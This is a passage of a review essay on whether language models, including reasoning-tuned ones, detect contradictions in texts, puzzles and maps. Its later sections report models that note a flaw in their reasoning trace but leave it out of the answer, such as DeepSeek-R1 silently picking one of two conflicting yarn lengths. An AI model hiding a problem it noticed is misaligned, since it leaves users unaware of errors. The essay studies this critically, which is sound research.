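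The same study is a chapter of van Moort's (2022) doctoral thesis, *What you read vs. what you know*, which gives the results for 47 Dutch readers. They were slower on their first pass through the target sentence when it was false, taking about 1,611 milliseconds over a false sentence that suited the preceding text, compared with 1,471 for a true one. When the sentence was true but the preceding text had suggested otherwise, they took 1,454 milliseconds, so the mismatch did not slow them. It did make them more likely to look back at earlier text. Readers were also slower on their first pass through the next sentence after a false one, but not after a mismatch with the preceding text.

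These results don't settle the question for Mary and the Smiths. Van Moort points out that the false sentences were outright errors while the mismatches with the text were only unlikely, so the strength of the conflict may explain the difference. A false statement about history is also not quite the same as rain in a fictional desert. And every conflict within a text relies on some general knowledge, such as the fact that cheeseburgers contain meat. But if people are also disrupted more by conflicts with what they know than by conflicts within a text, any such asymmetry in the models doesn't distinguish them from human readers.

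### The ratings

The models rated each story's coherence from 1 to 7 and, in response to separate prompts, its quality on a similar scale. Each gap in the table is the average rating of the consistent versions minus the average rating of the inconsistent ones.

| Model | Coherence, consistent | Coherence, inconsistent | Gap between these means | Gap as printed | Quality gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
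| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.26 | 6.03 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.47 | 4.61 | 1.86 | 1.66 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6.63 | 6.61 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 6.21 | 5.53 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.21 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.97 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 8B (reasoning) | 6.17 | 5.00 | 1.17 | 1.18 | 0.31 |

None of the coherence gaps that de Langis and colleagues report exactly matches the difference between their reported means. Rounding could explain the mismatch for Qwen3, but not for another model, whose gap is given as 0.00 although its means are 6.26 and 6.03. That model's means are also 0.23 apart on the 18 original pairs, so the zero looks like a mistake. These errors don't change the overall pattern. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-8B rated the inconsistent stories more than a point lower, Qwen2.5 72B rated them somewhat lower, and the other three models rated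 the two versions almost the same.

The R1-distilled Llama is the clearest case of the mismatch the study was designed to find. A probe of the model correctly classified 85% of stories as consistent or inconsistent at the target sentence, but the model gave the inconsistent stories an average rating of 5.97.

The wording of the questions may partly explain the small gaps. Two of the three wordings ask how "coherent or consistent" the story seems. The other first tells the model that it will be asked how good the story was, then asks it to rate the story's "quality" from 1 for poor coherence to 7 for high coherence. A third of the coherence prompts therefore mix coherence with quality, which the study tries to measure separately. Among the models whose ratings separated the versions at all, quality ratings differed much less between versions than coherence ratings did, so this wording could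 have reduced the gaps. De Langis and colleagues don't break down the results by wording, so we can't tell whether it did.

The quality ratings are hard to use as evidence because one odd sentence may not make a story much worse. Qwen3-8B gave the consistent stories an average of 4.06 and the inconsistent ones 3.75, and the R1-distilled Llama gave them 5.15 and 5.09. De Langis and colleagues treat these small gaps as a weakness, though they also note that unexpected events are often what makes a story good.

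They also asked the models to answer "True" or "False" to the statement that the story seems coherent and consistent, in case a forced choice would reveal more. They report that this didn't improve performance, but show the results only in a chart, without figures. A forced choice might well be no better for stories like these. A model that considers a story coherent apart from one strange sentence could reasonably answer "True", just as many human readers in Frick and Schüler's experiments pressed the key for "consistent".

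The study also converts the ratings into accuracy scores like those for the probes, without explaining how, and these scores don't agree well with the averages. Qwen2.5 7B gave the two versions practically the same average coherence rating, but its accuracy is 0.720. Qwen3-8B has the second-largest gap in quality ratings but the lowest accuracy for quality, 0.414. According to the caption, coherence ratings are above chance only for large models, but Qwen3-8B's score of 0.737 is higher than that of Qwen2.5 72B. Until these discrepancies are explained, it is safer to rely on the averages.

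### Between the target sentence and the rating

The probes did worse at the end of the story than at the target sentence, especially in the small models. De Langis and colleagues offer two possible explanations. The distinction may fade as the model processes the rest of the story, so the model can no longer access it when it gives a rating. Or the information may remain in the activations at the target sentence, where attention can still retrieve it, and the model doesn't copy it forward to every later token.

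They support the first explanation by pointing out that Llama 3.1 70B had the best probe result at the end of the story and also the largest gap in its ratings. But Qwen2.5 72B had the same probe result, 0.817, and a gap less than half as large. Qwen3-8B had the second-largest gap despite having one of the worst probe results at the end, 0.625. With six models, the pattern is too irregular to support either explanation.

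The second explanation fits better with how transformers work. The activations at the word "cheeseburger" don't change after the model has computed them, and attention heads at any later token can draw on them. Unlike a person who has forgotten a sentence and has to reread it, the model can still retrieve information about the conflict from these activations, even if the signal at the final token is weak.

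The last token of the story is also an odd place to look for the cause of a rating. Most of the prompts put the question after the story, so activations at that token can't reflect the question, and the model may have had no cue yet to gather evidence about coherence. Probing the last token before the rating would be more revealing, because the model has processed both the story and the question by then. If a probe could still identify the inconsistent stories there, the information would be present when the model produces the rating, and the failure would lie in how the model used it. If the probe couldn't, the model probably never retrieved the information. De Langis and colleagues report no such test.

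A reasoning-tuned model has a much longer gap between story and rating because it writes a whole trace in between. At each token of the trace, it has another chance to attend to the cheeseburger sentence.

### Did reasoning improve the ratings?

De Langis and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models' final ratings "do not substantially improve". They base this on comparisons of Qwen3-8B with Qwen2.5 7B and of the R1-distilled Llama with the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B.

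The first comparison seems to show the opposite. By the printed figures, the gap was 0.04 for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.18 for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B gap is also larger than the gap for Qwen2.5 72B, which has nine times as many parameters. Only the undocumented accuracy scores support the researchers' reading, since they are almost the same for the two small Qwen models, at 0.720 and 0.737.

This doesn't prove that reasoning helped. Qwen3 is a later generation than Qwen2.5 and was trained differently, which could also have made Qwen3-8B better at judging stories. The researchers could have isolated the effect of reasoning by running Qwen3-8B on the same stories with its reasoning switched on and off.

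In the other comparison, the gap was 0.20 for the R1-distilled model and 0.23 for the ordinary Llama, so there is no sign of a benefit. These two models at least belong to the same family and have the same number of parameters, but DeepSeek's distillation may have weakened some of the ordinary model's other abilities. Distillation on mathematics and code may also help less with reading stories than the training Qwen3-8B received.

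One reasoning-tuned model rated the inconsistent stories clearly lower, and the other rated them barely lower. Two models, both small, are too few to support a general conclusion about reasoning in either direction.

### Two excerpts about metacognition

De Langis and colleagues suggest that the models give high ratings because they lack metacognition, and they use the reasoning models to test this. If this is right, the ratings of models that write out their thoughts should better separate coherent from incoherent stories.

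The ratings can't really test whether a model monitors its own processing, because a trace could improve a rating just by giving the model more chances to compare sentences. The traces are better evidence, since they might show whether the model flagged the conflict before it chose a rating.

De Langis and colleagues print two short excerpts, both from Qwen3-8B. In the first, the model lists coherence, along with character development and plot, as something that makes a story high quality. The researchers present this as an example of a model stating the link between quality and coherence. But the model is working out what the question means, and it doesn't mention any conflict in the story or anything about its own reading.

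In the second excerpt, the model writes that it needs to check for inconsistencies. It then calls it "a bit odd" that a character named Bill does extra workouts before and after his walks, because the walks may already be part of his exercise. The researchers classify this as a false positive. The model sets itself the right task, which is a modest form of control over its own work, but it picks out a harmless detail and criticizes it only mildly. The excerpt ends before showing whether the model dismissed the point or lowered its rating because of it.

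Neither excerpt shows a model flagging a real conflict. The appendix has no further traces, and the study includes no excerpt from the R1-distilled Llama and no count of how often the traces mentioned the cheeseburger, the desert rain or any of the other target sentences. The preprint by de Langis and colleagues nevertheless headed this part "Reasoning models reveal partial metacognitive awareness". The published version changed the heading to "Reasoning models and metacognitive awareness", which no longer makes a claim, but kept the same text and excerpts.

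The missing count matters because very different behaviour can produce the same average rating. Qwen3-8B's average of 5.00 for the inconsistent stories could mean that it registered conflicts faintly and usually took about a point off. It could also mean that it flagged the conflict in 37% of its traces and gave those stories a 3, but missed it in the rest and gave them an average of 6.17, the same as the consistent stories. With 30 prompts for each of 50 stories, the coherence test alone should have produced about 1,500 traces from Qwen3-8B. Someone could record from them, for both versions of every story, whether the model named the two conflicting passages and what rating it then gave.

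## Do reasoning models detect contradictions better than models that answer directly?

Whether a model should give a lower rating to a story about rain in the desert is partly a matter of taste. Researchers can avoid this by creating the contradiction themselves and asking a question with a right answer. Several teams have done so with logic puzzles, maps, stories and longer documents, and tested more reasoning-tuned models than the two small ones that rated Mary's story.

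### Chains of rules

Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave logic puzzles to seven open-weight models that answer directly and nine reasoning-tuned ones. With letters in place of the random names they used, a contradictory puzzle looks like this:

- If A then B. If B then C. If C then D. If D then E. If E then F.
- If P then Q.
- A holds.
- C is false.
- Is F true? Answer True, False or Indeterminate.

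The rule about P and Q is irrelevant. A leads to B and B leads to C, so C must be true, but the puzzle also states that C is false. A model has to work out C to find this conflict. Comparing the denial with the question isn't enough, because the question is about F. Islam and colleagues count "Indeterminate" as the correct answer.

The models that answer directly almost never gave it. Six of them scored zero, and the seventh, Mistral Small 3.2, gave it once in 320 attempts. The reasoning-tuned models scored between 0.075 and 0.725, most of them on 40 puzzles each. The table shows six of the reasoning-tuned models, with separate scores for puzzles that state the denial before the rules and puzzles that state it after.

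| Reasoning-tuned model | Denial first | Denial last | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.725 |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.725 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.675 |
| R1-distilled Qwen 7B | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.425 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

Four of these models did much better when the denial came last, but two others that Islam and colleagues tested did better when it came first.

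The striking gap between the two groups may reflect how the models chose to answer as well as what they detected. The prompt describes the model as a "flawless logical reasoning engine" and restricts it to the rules provided, but includes no instruction to answer "Indeterminate" if the rules conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so a model could notice the conflict and still defend "True".

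The consistent puzzles don't help answer this question, because the correct answer to all of them is "True". Gemma 3 27B, which answered directly, got all of the longest consistent puzzles right and all of the contradictory ones wrong. A program that always printed "True" would have scored the same. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that without a better balance of answers, their results can't establish whether a model detected a contradiction.

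A model can also answer "Indeterminate" correctly for the wrong reason. It might take "C is false" to mean that the chain breaks at C, and conclude that nothing follows about F. It would then get credit for the answer without noticing that the rules also make C true. The reasoning traces might show how often this happened, but Islam and colleagues leave analysis of the traces to future work.

False alarms seem to have been rare. On puzzles with one irrelevant rule and no contradiction, every model was correct at least 95% of the time, so none can have answered "Indeterminate" to more than about one in 20. But these puzzles never state that something is false, so a model that answers "Indeterminate" whenever it reads such a statement would do well on both these and the contradictory puzzles. Adding a denial that contradicts nothing, such as "Q is false", to some of the consistent puzzles would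 show whether any model does this.

The benefit of reasoning can vary widely, as two pairs of related models show. Ordinary Llama 3.1 8B never answered "Indeterminate", while the R1-distilled Llama of the same size did so in 29 of 40 puzzles, although its ratings had barely separated the paired stories. Gemma 4 12B never gave that answer when responding directly, and a slightly different version that could reason at length gave it in only 3 of 40. The models that answered directly were also limited to 128 tokens, which left them little room to work through the rules.

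### When "inconsistent" is an allowed answer

In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (June 2025), Lin, Tao and colleagues reported a test that removes some of this ambiguity. They gave models a self-contradictory list of distances and directions between places on a fictional map. To give an invented example, such a list might say that B is 3 units east of A, C is 2 units east of B, and A is 1 unit east of C. They asked the models to work out how two of the places were related, or to answer "INCONSISTENT" if they detected a contradiction.

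Lin and colleagues also gave the models a consistent map in the same format, without the extra option. The last column shows how often the models got east–west and north–south relations wrong on that map.

| Model | Flagged the contradiction | Errors on the consistent map |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 99% | 0% / 3% |
| o1-mini (reasoning) | 91% | 6% / 6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 58% | 27% / 26% |
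| R1-distilled Qwen 7B (reasoning) | 41% | 55% / 57% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 81% / 74% |
| R1-distilled Llama 8B (reasoning) | 31% | 80% / 73% |
| Qwen2 7B | 22% | 74% / 84% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 73% / 72% |
| DeepSeek-V2 16B | 12% | 83% / 75% |
| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 76% / 77% |

DeepSeek built R1 and V3 on the same base model, and R1 flagged the contradiction 20 percentage points more often than V3. The two small distilled models also beat the ordinary Llama and Qwen models nearest to them by about 20 points. Every model was prompted to write a step-by-step analysis, so the advantage probably comes from reasoning training rather than just from having room to write.

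The last column suggests why the training helped. To find the contradiction, a model has to add up the distances and see that they don't agree. The three models that made the fewest errors on the consistent map were also the best at flagging the contradiction. GPT-4o got most relations wrong even when the map was consistent, so it was in no position to notice that the distances didn't add up. (Guessing should produce errors about half the time, so the models with rates above 70% may have been systematically reversing directions.)

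Telling a model that it may answer "INCONSISTENT" makes clear what it should do if it finds a conflict. It also alerts the model that there may be one, much as Winograd and Johnston's question about sentences that don't fit may have prompted children to look for the error. This may partly explain why the ordinary models scored between 9% and 38% here but about zero on the logic puzzles. But the R1-distilled Llama scored 31% with the explicit option, lower than its score on the logic puzzles without it, probably because the arithmetic was too hard for it. Neither team ran its test both with and without the option, so its effect is unknown.

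The test includes no consistent maps, so we don't know how often o4-mini would wrongly answer "INCONSISTENT" on one. The test may also have used only one contradictory map, because the 380 samples Lin and colleagues report match the number of ordered pairs among the 20 places on their fictional map.

### Plot holes

Contradictions in stories are harder to construct, because a careless edit may produce a story that still makes sense. *Finding Flawed Fictions* (Ahuja, Sclar and Tsvetkov, 2025) introduces a procedure for planting them in published short stories. One model divides a story into three acts and lists facts established in the first. Another rewrites the whole story as if one of those facts were false. The procedure then joins the original first act to the rewritten second and third acts.

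In one resulting story, refugees walk along a road on a late October afternoon, but later they plod through morning mist under blooming branches. GPT-4o filtered out edits that didn't seem to create a contradiction, and at least three people checked each remaining story. The FlawedFictions benchmark consists of 207 stories that passed and 207 unaltered ones. The stories average about 730 words.

Ahuja and colleagues report precision, the share of flagged stories that really were flawed, and recall, the share of flawed stories that the model flagged. As the two groups are the same size, the false-alarm rate is

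$$\text{false alarms} = \text{recall} \times \frac{1 - \text{precision}}{\text{precision}}$$

| Model or readers | Flawed stories flagged | Unaltered stories flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83% | 31% | 0.76 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning off | 88% | 56% | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning on | 87% | 41% | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 51% | 31% | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, told to analyse the story first | 45% | 18% | 0.64 |
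| o1, low effort | 44% | 3% | 0.71 |
| o1, high effort | 40% | 3% | 0.69 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 17% | 7% | 0.55 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 37% | 12% | 0.62 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 57% | 31% | 0.63 |
| English students | 64% | 12% | 0.76 |

The two Claude 3.7 rows compare the same model with reasoning on and off, a comparison missing from the paired-story study. Reasoning didn't help Claude 3.7 catch more flawed stories, but it cut false alarms from 56% to 41%. GPT-4o also raised fewer false alarms when the prompt told it to analyse the story first, though it missed a few more flaws. In these cases, the extra text seems to have helped the models discard weak objections.

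With more reasoning, by contrast, o3-mini flagged many more stories, both flawed and unaltered. Its average trace grew from under 1,000 tokens at low effort to over 5,000 at high effort. Going from medium to high effort, it caught another 20% of the flawed stories but also flagged another 19% of the unaltered ones. That looks like a shift in response bias rather than better detection.

The models also had to identify a sentence containing the error and one that it contradicts. On this task, a program that never flags anything scores 0.50, because it is right about every unaltered story. o3-mini scored 0.52 at low reasoning effort and 0.47 at high effort. Ahuja and colleagues observed that reasoning models often settle on a mistaken idea about a plot hole and keep arguing for it.

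The models did much worse on a second set of longer stories, which averaged 2,700 words. o3-mini at high effort flagged 84% of the flawed stories and about 93% of the unaltered ones. Claude 3.7 flagged 81% of the flawed stories and about 70% of the unaltered ones with reasoning, compared with 90% and 88% without it. o1 had the highest accuracy, 0.61, which it reached by flagging few stories, only 29% of the flawed ones and about 9% of the unaltered ones.

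People who reviewed a sample of the models' false alarms found some of them reasonable, accepting 4 of o3-mini's 17 and 8 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 37. Ahuja and colleagues removed the stories with accepted objections before calculating the final scores. But many objections were misreadings, in which models flagged a character's bluff or the magic in a fairy tale. The nine English students in the human comparison rarely made such mistakes and more often overlooked a detail.

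In another test, GPT-4o added context to the flawed stories to explain the contradictions away. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were much worse at telling flawed stories from these repaired ones than from stories that had been sound all along. No one checked that the repairs worked, so some of the repaired stories may still have been flawed. But the result resembles the trouble probes had with Mary's story once Joan's mistake explained the cheeseburger.

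These scores are out of date, since all the models are from early 2025 or before. Later work has mostly used the idea for other purposes. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) uses the yes-or-no question about plot holes to train reasoning models. This works because a program can check the answer against the label. *Lost in Stories* (2026) measures how often models contradict themselves in their own long stories, not whether they can spot planted contradictions. Nobody appears to have published FlawedFictions scores for the leading models of 2026.

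### Contradictions in longer documents

A more recent result comes from ContraDoc, a set of news articles, Wikipedia pages and stories that Li, Raheja and Kumar published in 2024. It has 449 documents with a planted contradiction and 442 without one. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Evidence Extraction and Metrics for Document Inconsistency Detection with LLMs*, describe eight types of contradiction, from plain negation ("donated her kidney" and "never donated her kidney") to conflicts of emotion, such as a rescue team that searches for a boy worriedly in one sentence and happily in another.

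Tan and colleagues tested two models without reasoning training. In one condition, they used a second prompt to tell the model to review its answer and change it unless it was very confident. In October 2026, Liu, Xue and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol on the same documents in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026).

| Model | Contradictory documents flagged | Other documents flagged |
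|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | 62% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 90B, after review | 27% | 12% |
| GPT-4o | 76% | 40% |
| GPT-4o, after review | 67% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 69% | 13% |

Having a model review its answer doesn't reliably help either. It helped GPT-4o, which withdrew far more false alarms than correct flags. But Llama 3.2 mainly flagged fewer contradictions after review, and its accuracy fell from 68% to 58%.

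A model can correctly flag a document as contradictory without finding the planted contradiction. When GPT-4o correctly flagged a document on its first attempt, its quoted evidence included the planted sentence only 70% of the time. It both flagged the document and quoted that sentence in 54% of all the contradictory documents.

GPT-6 Sol missed 31% of the contradictory documents, so the task is not solved. Its result doesn't test reasoning against direct answering, because Liu and colleagues asked it for a verdict and a probability without an explanation and don't specify how much it reasoned beforehand. It caught a smaller share of the contradictory documents than GPT-4o did on its first attempt, and its main advantage is fewer false alarms. The two models were also given different prompts. No comparable scores seem to be available for the strongest models of late 2026.

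GPT-6 Sol caught some kinds of contradiction much more often than others: 90% of negations and conflicting numbers, 71% of conflicts in content or fact, and 40% of conflicts in opinion or emotion. It also caught 93% of contradictions made by inserting a sentence but only 53% of those made by replacing one. Replacements may be harder to catch because they can remove the statement that would have most obviously conflicted with the new sentence.

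People also find such contradictions hard to detect. In *LegalWiz* (Mantravadi, Dalmia and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers detected only 43% of the contradictions planted in synthetic legal documents. A model that misses a third of the contradictions in ContraDoc may still do better than a careful reader.

### Which contradictions does reasoning help with?

Reasoning helps most clearly when a model must calculate or derive something before the contradiction becomes visible. On Lin and colleagues' map, for example, the distances appear consistent until someone adds them up. A written trace lets the model keep the intermediate results, and training on mathematics gives it practice in producing them. The results on rule chains also suggest that reasoning helps in such cases, but they are weaker evidence because it is unclear what "Indeterminate" means.

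Each statement in a story is usually easy to understand, but many pairs of statements might conflict. A document of 38 sentences, about the average in ContraDoc, contains 703 pairs of sentences. A model can examine only a fraction of them in its reasoning trace, so it needs some other way to find the pairs worth checking. Ahuja and colleagues suggest this as one reason longer reasoning might not be enough. The model must also decide whether the two sentences in a pair really conflict, and mathematical training may be less useful for judging whether a character is bluffing.

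GPT-6 Sol shows a similar divide on another set of texts, step-by-step solutions in which people had marked contradictions. Liu and colleagues averaged its accuracy on contradictory solutions with its accuracy on sound ones. The result was 84% for arithmetic problems but only 48% to 61% for three kinds of reading and common-sense questions, where guessing would give 50%. The labels also cover reasoning that is incoherent but not contradictory, so some of the errors may be disagreements about what counts as a contradiction.

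The evidence doesn't show that reasoning models are generally better at detecting contradictions in prose. When it reasoned, Claude 3.7 got better at telling contradictory texts from consistent ones, while o3-mini mostly became more likely to object and o1 hardly changed. Spotting the contradiction in the example of Mary's cheeseburger takes only one short inference, so being better at derivations may not help reasoning models much there.

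## Do models notice a flaw in their reasoning and leave it out of the answer or the score?

Most of the scores for logic puzzles, maps and documents depend only on a model's final answer. A reasoning model that doesn't mention a contradiction in its answer may still have written about it in its trace. Qwen3-8B's remark about Bill's extra workouts is only weak evidence of this. Better evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers have deliberately added flaws to problems and compared models' traces with their final answers.

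### Doubting a question and answering it anyway

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, gave models questions that lacked a necessary piece of information. Some were formulas to evaluate, such as ln(*a* + *b*), with no value given for *a* or *b*. Others were school word problems with a number removed, such as finding how far James runs in a week without being told the number of sprints. A missing premise differs from an inconsistency, but in both cases the model can either report the flaw or carry on.

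To measure suspicion, the researchers split each trace into steps at the blank lines, and GPT-4o judged each step three times for doubt about whether the question had a solution. A trace counted as suspicious if it had at least one doubtful step. To count as abstaining, the model had to identify the missing premise in its final answer and either decline to answer or ask for the information.

| Reasoning model | Questions | Doubt in the trace | Abstained in the answer |
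|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Formulas | 100% | 6% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Formulas | 100% | 42% |
| s1.1 32B | Formulas | 100% | 18% |
| QwQ 32B | Formulas | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Word problems | 95.5% | 16.5% |
| R1-distilled Qwen 32B | Word problems | 83.3% | 24.6% |
| s1.1 32B | Word problems | 100% | 16.0% |

On the word problems, at least 79% of DeepSeek-R1's replies must have combined doubt in the trace with an answer that didn't abstain.

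The suspicion figures could be inflated, because R1's traces for these problems averaged 54 steps. If GPT-4o wrongly marked 5% of steps as doubtful, 94% of the traces would contain at least one such step by chance. Fan and colleagues don't report suspicion rates for the complete problems, which would show whether this happened. But most of the doubt is probably real. Chance errors would first appear around step 16 on average, whereas R1's first doubt came at about step 2. R1 also used words such as "perhaps" and "might" about ten times as often as it did on complete problems.

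The abstention figures may also exaggerate the gap because a reply can tell the user about the flaw and still not count as abstaining. For example, a model might say that the problem doesn't give the number of sprints, then assume three and calculate a distance.

Unlike R1, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 56% of the word problems, slightly more than any of the five ordinary models, which ranged from 44% to 55%. R1 did abstain 84% of the time when the flaw was blatant, as when a story about cookies ended with a question about pencils.

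Fan and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary Qwen2.5 7B on 50 of R1's replies to the unsolvable formulas. The model then wrote much longer replies to word problems and abstained less often. Fifty examples seem more likely to have taught it a way of responding than to have destroyed its ability to see that a number is missing. This suggests a less drastic explanation than Fan and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models lack critical thinking.

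### Two lengths for the same yarn

In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models on actual contradictions. In one of their problems, Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn and her grandmother uses half a skein. A skein contains 364 yards, so Mariah must have used 91, but the researchers inserted a sentence stating that she used 182.

DeepSeek-R1 returned to this conflict repeatedly in its trace. It considered whether the quarter was a red herring and whether the problem contained a mistranslation or a misprint. It wrote that the two statements contradict each other. Then it guessed that it was meant to ignore the fraction, used 182 yards for each person and arrived at 364.

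The final answer gives this total without a warning. It includes the remark that 182 yards is half a skein, which conflicts with the quarter in the question, but users would have to notice the conflict themselves. R1 had flagged the inconsistency and explained it correctly, but only in its trace.

The full test contains 1,200 flawed problems. In half of them, the researchers inserted a statement that contradicts the other statements, and the other half include a worked solution with a mistake. Each model received every problem twice, once alone and once with an instruction to check for errors. The table shows how often some of the models correctly reported the flaw.

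| Model | Not told to check | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 14.4% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning off | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning on | 35.3% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 20.6% | 59.9% |
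| Qwen3 8B, reasoning on | 26.8% | 57.2% |

Li and colleagues suggest that models such as o4-mini detect the flaws internally but don't report them. The figures don't establish this, because the instruction to check may have led the models to the flaws. To show that the models had already noticed, the researchers would have to count the traces that mention the flaw without that instruction, but they give only examples.

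Reply lengths offer some indirect support. On the easiest problems, R1 wrote an average of 956 tokens for sound problems, 2,590 for flawed ones and 1,014 for flawed ones that came with the instruction to check. The largest Qwen3 model showed the same pattern, with 1,529, 3,629 and 1,776. If finding the flaw took most of the extra tokens, the instruction shouldn't have shortened the replies so much. These models probably spent most of those tokens looking for a way to answer despite the flaw. The pattern is much weaker for o3-mini, which still wrote 1,023 tokens with the instruction, compared with 328 for a sound problem.

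DeepSeek R1 was better than DeepSeek V3 at flagging the contradictory map, where "INCONSISTENT" was an allowed answer. Here, where the prompt didn't invite objections, R1 reported flaws 21 percentage points less often than V3. When told to check, the two models were about equal. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but R1's training seems to have made it no worse at finding flaws and much less likely to volunteer them. Reasoning doesn't have this effect in general, because both Qwen3 models in the table volunteered more flaws with reasoning switched on.

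### Naming a major error and giving 11 out of 14

Grading is closer to rating a story's coherence, because the model has to turn whatever it notices into a number. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 exam answers by high-school students. Each model received the problem, a reference solution and a marking scheme, and had to analyse the student's steps before giving a score.

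No model matched the expert's score on more than 38% of the answers, and the models were off by at least two points on 26% to 49% of them. By contrast, when a second human marker scored 50 of the answers, the two human scores were identical for 82% of them and never two points apart.

In one answer, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x* instead of sin 2*x*, then worked on the wrong function. The expert gave the answer 2 points out of 14. Gemini 3 Pro called the substitution a "Major Error" but gave 11 points. It awarded most of the credit for the later steps because their logic still held, and noted that the wrong function happened to have the same minimum as the right one.

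In another case, a student checked only the first three terms of a sequence before concluding that the whole sequence was geometric, and later added up a series incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro identified both errors. It took off one point for the incomplete proof and gave 10 out of 14, while the expert gave 5.

Mao and colleagues infer that the failure lies less in detecting errors than in the policy for scoring them. Two of their four case studies support this directly. The researchers selected all four from the 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro's score was off by two points or more. They sorted the 64 by type of disagreement but didn't count how often the model had named the error that cost the student marks. The types don't provide that count either, because one of them, with 20 cases, is defined as logical gaps that the model overlooks, yet it includes the proof that Gemini 3 Pro had identified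 as incomplete.

A third case study is ambiguous. Gemini 3 Pro acknowledged that a student had skipped some algebra, but assumed the student had done it and gave full marks, where the expert gave 9. In the remaining case, it failed to detect the flaw and mistook an unfinished argument for a valid alternative method.

Other results in the same study count somewhat against the scoring-policy explanation. The researchers showed the models two other marked answers to the same problem, which should help a model that spots the errors but penalises them too lightly. Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 Plus still matched the expert less than 40% of the time, although two examples may not be enough to show how strict a marker is. Asking for a separate verification phase before scoring didn't help either, and the share of large errors rose from 29% to 35%.

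### Keeping quiet about conflicting instructions

Models also carry on when the user's own instructions conflict. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains requests with incompatible requirements, such as an email that must have exactly five sentences and at least ten. Human annotators revised any conflict that was open to interpretation.

Many models did well when the researchers asked them directly whether a request contained conflicting requirements. DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 91.5%, compared with 87.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 84.9% for GPT-4o. These scores are less impressive than they sound, because a program that always answered "Yes" would score about 67%, but all three are well above that.

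The models behaved differently when they simply received the request. When the request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the email or other text without mentioning them in 97.5% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the user about the conflict most often, in 45% of cases. It usually did this by asking for clarification, but in 9% of cases it resolved the conflict itself and said so.

These figures, like those for flawed mathematics problems, compare two different prompts. They show that GPT-4o can usually recognise such conflicts, but it may not have recognised them while writing the email. Neither of He and colleagues' measures includes a reasoning trace, so this is weaker evidence of a noticed but unreported flaw than the trace in which R1 struggled with the yarn.

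Nobody appears to have published a count of how often models notice a contradiction in a story but leave it out of their answer or score. Fan and colleagues come closest, but they studied missing information, in models from early 2025. Other published counts of mismatches between traces and answers mostly measure different problems. For instance, *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of reasoning in several languages, has a category for traces that contain conflicting facts, but those conflicts are in the model's own reasoning rather than in a text it has read.

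### Why would a model drop a flaw it has put into words?

Suppose a model writes in its trace that a strict vegetarian has just ordered a cheeseburger, then gives Mary's story a 6. At least five explanations are possible, and each suggests a different test.

| Explanation | What it means for Mary's story | A test |
|---|---|---|
| The model discounts the flaw | The cheeseburger is a small slip in a good story | Make the plot depend on Mary's diet and see whether the rating falls |
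| It repairs the story silently | Mary has presumably given up her diet | Ask afterwards whether she is still a vegetarian |
| It follows a lenient scoring rule | Only a story that falls apart deserves a low rating | State how many points a contradiction costs |
| It obeys a demand for a bare number | The reply has no room for a comment | Allow a sentence of comment beside the rating |
| It never used the thought | The rating was already settled | Delete the sentence from the trace and let the model continue |

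More than one of these may be true of the same reply. For example, a model might partly repair the story, decide that the remaining problem is minor and apply a lenient rule to it.

The instruction to answer with only a number explains the least. It can account for a missing comment but not for a high rating, since the model could still have answered 3 instead of 6. It also doesn't explain the yarn problem, where R1 wrote out a full solution and could easily have added a warning.

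Silent repair best describes R1's response to that problem. R1 chose one of the two lengths and calculated from it, so its answer makes sense only if the fraction was a mistake. That is a reasonable guess in a mathematics exercise, where questions normally have one right answer and a strange number is often a misprint, but R1 should have told the user. Researchers could identify such cases by adapting the grading instructions in *RFEval* (2026), a test of reasoning faithfulness. These instructions distinguish a later step that explicitly identifies an earlier flaw from one that ignores it and continues with different logic. For Mary's story, researchers would find where the model adopts a reading and check whether it tells the user.

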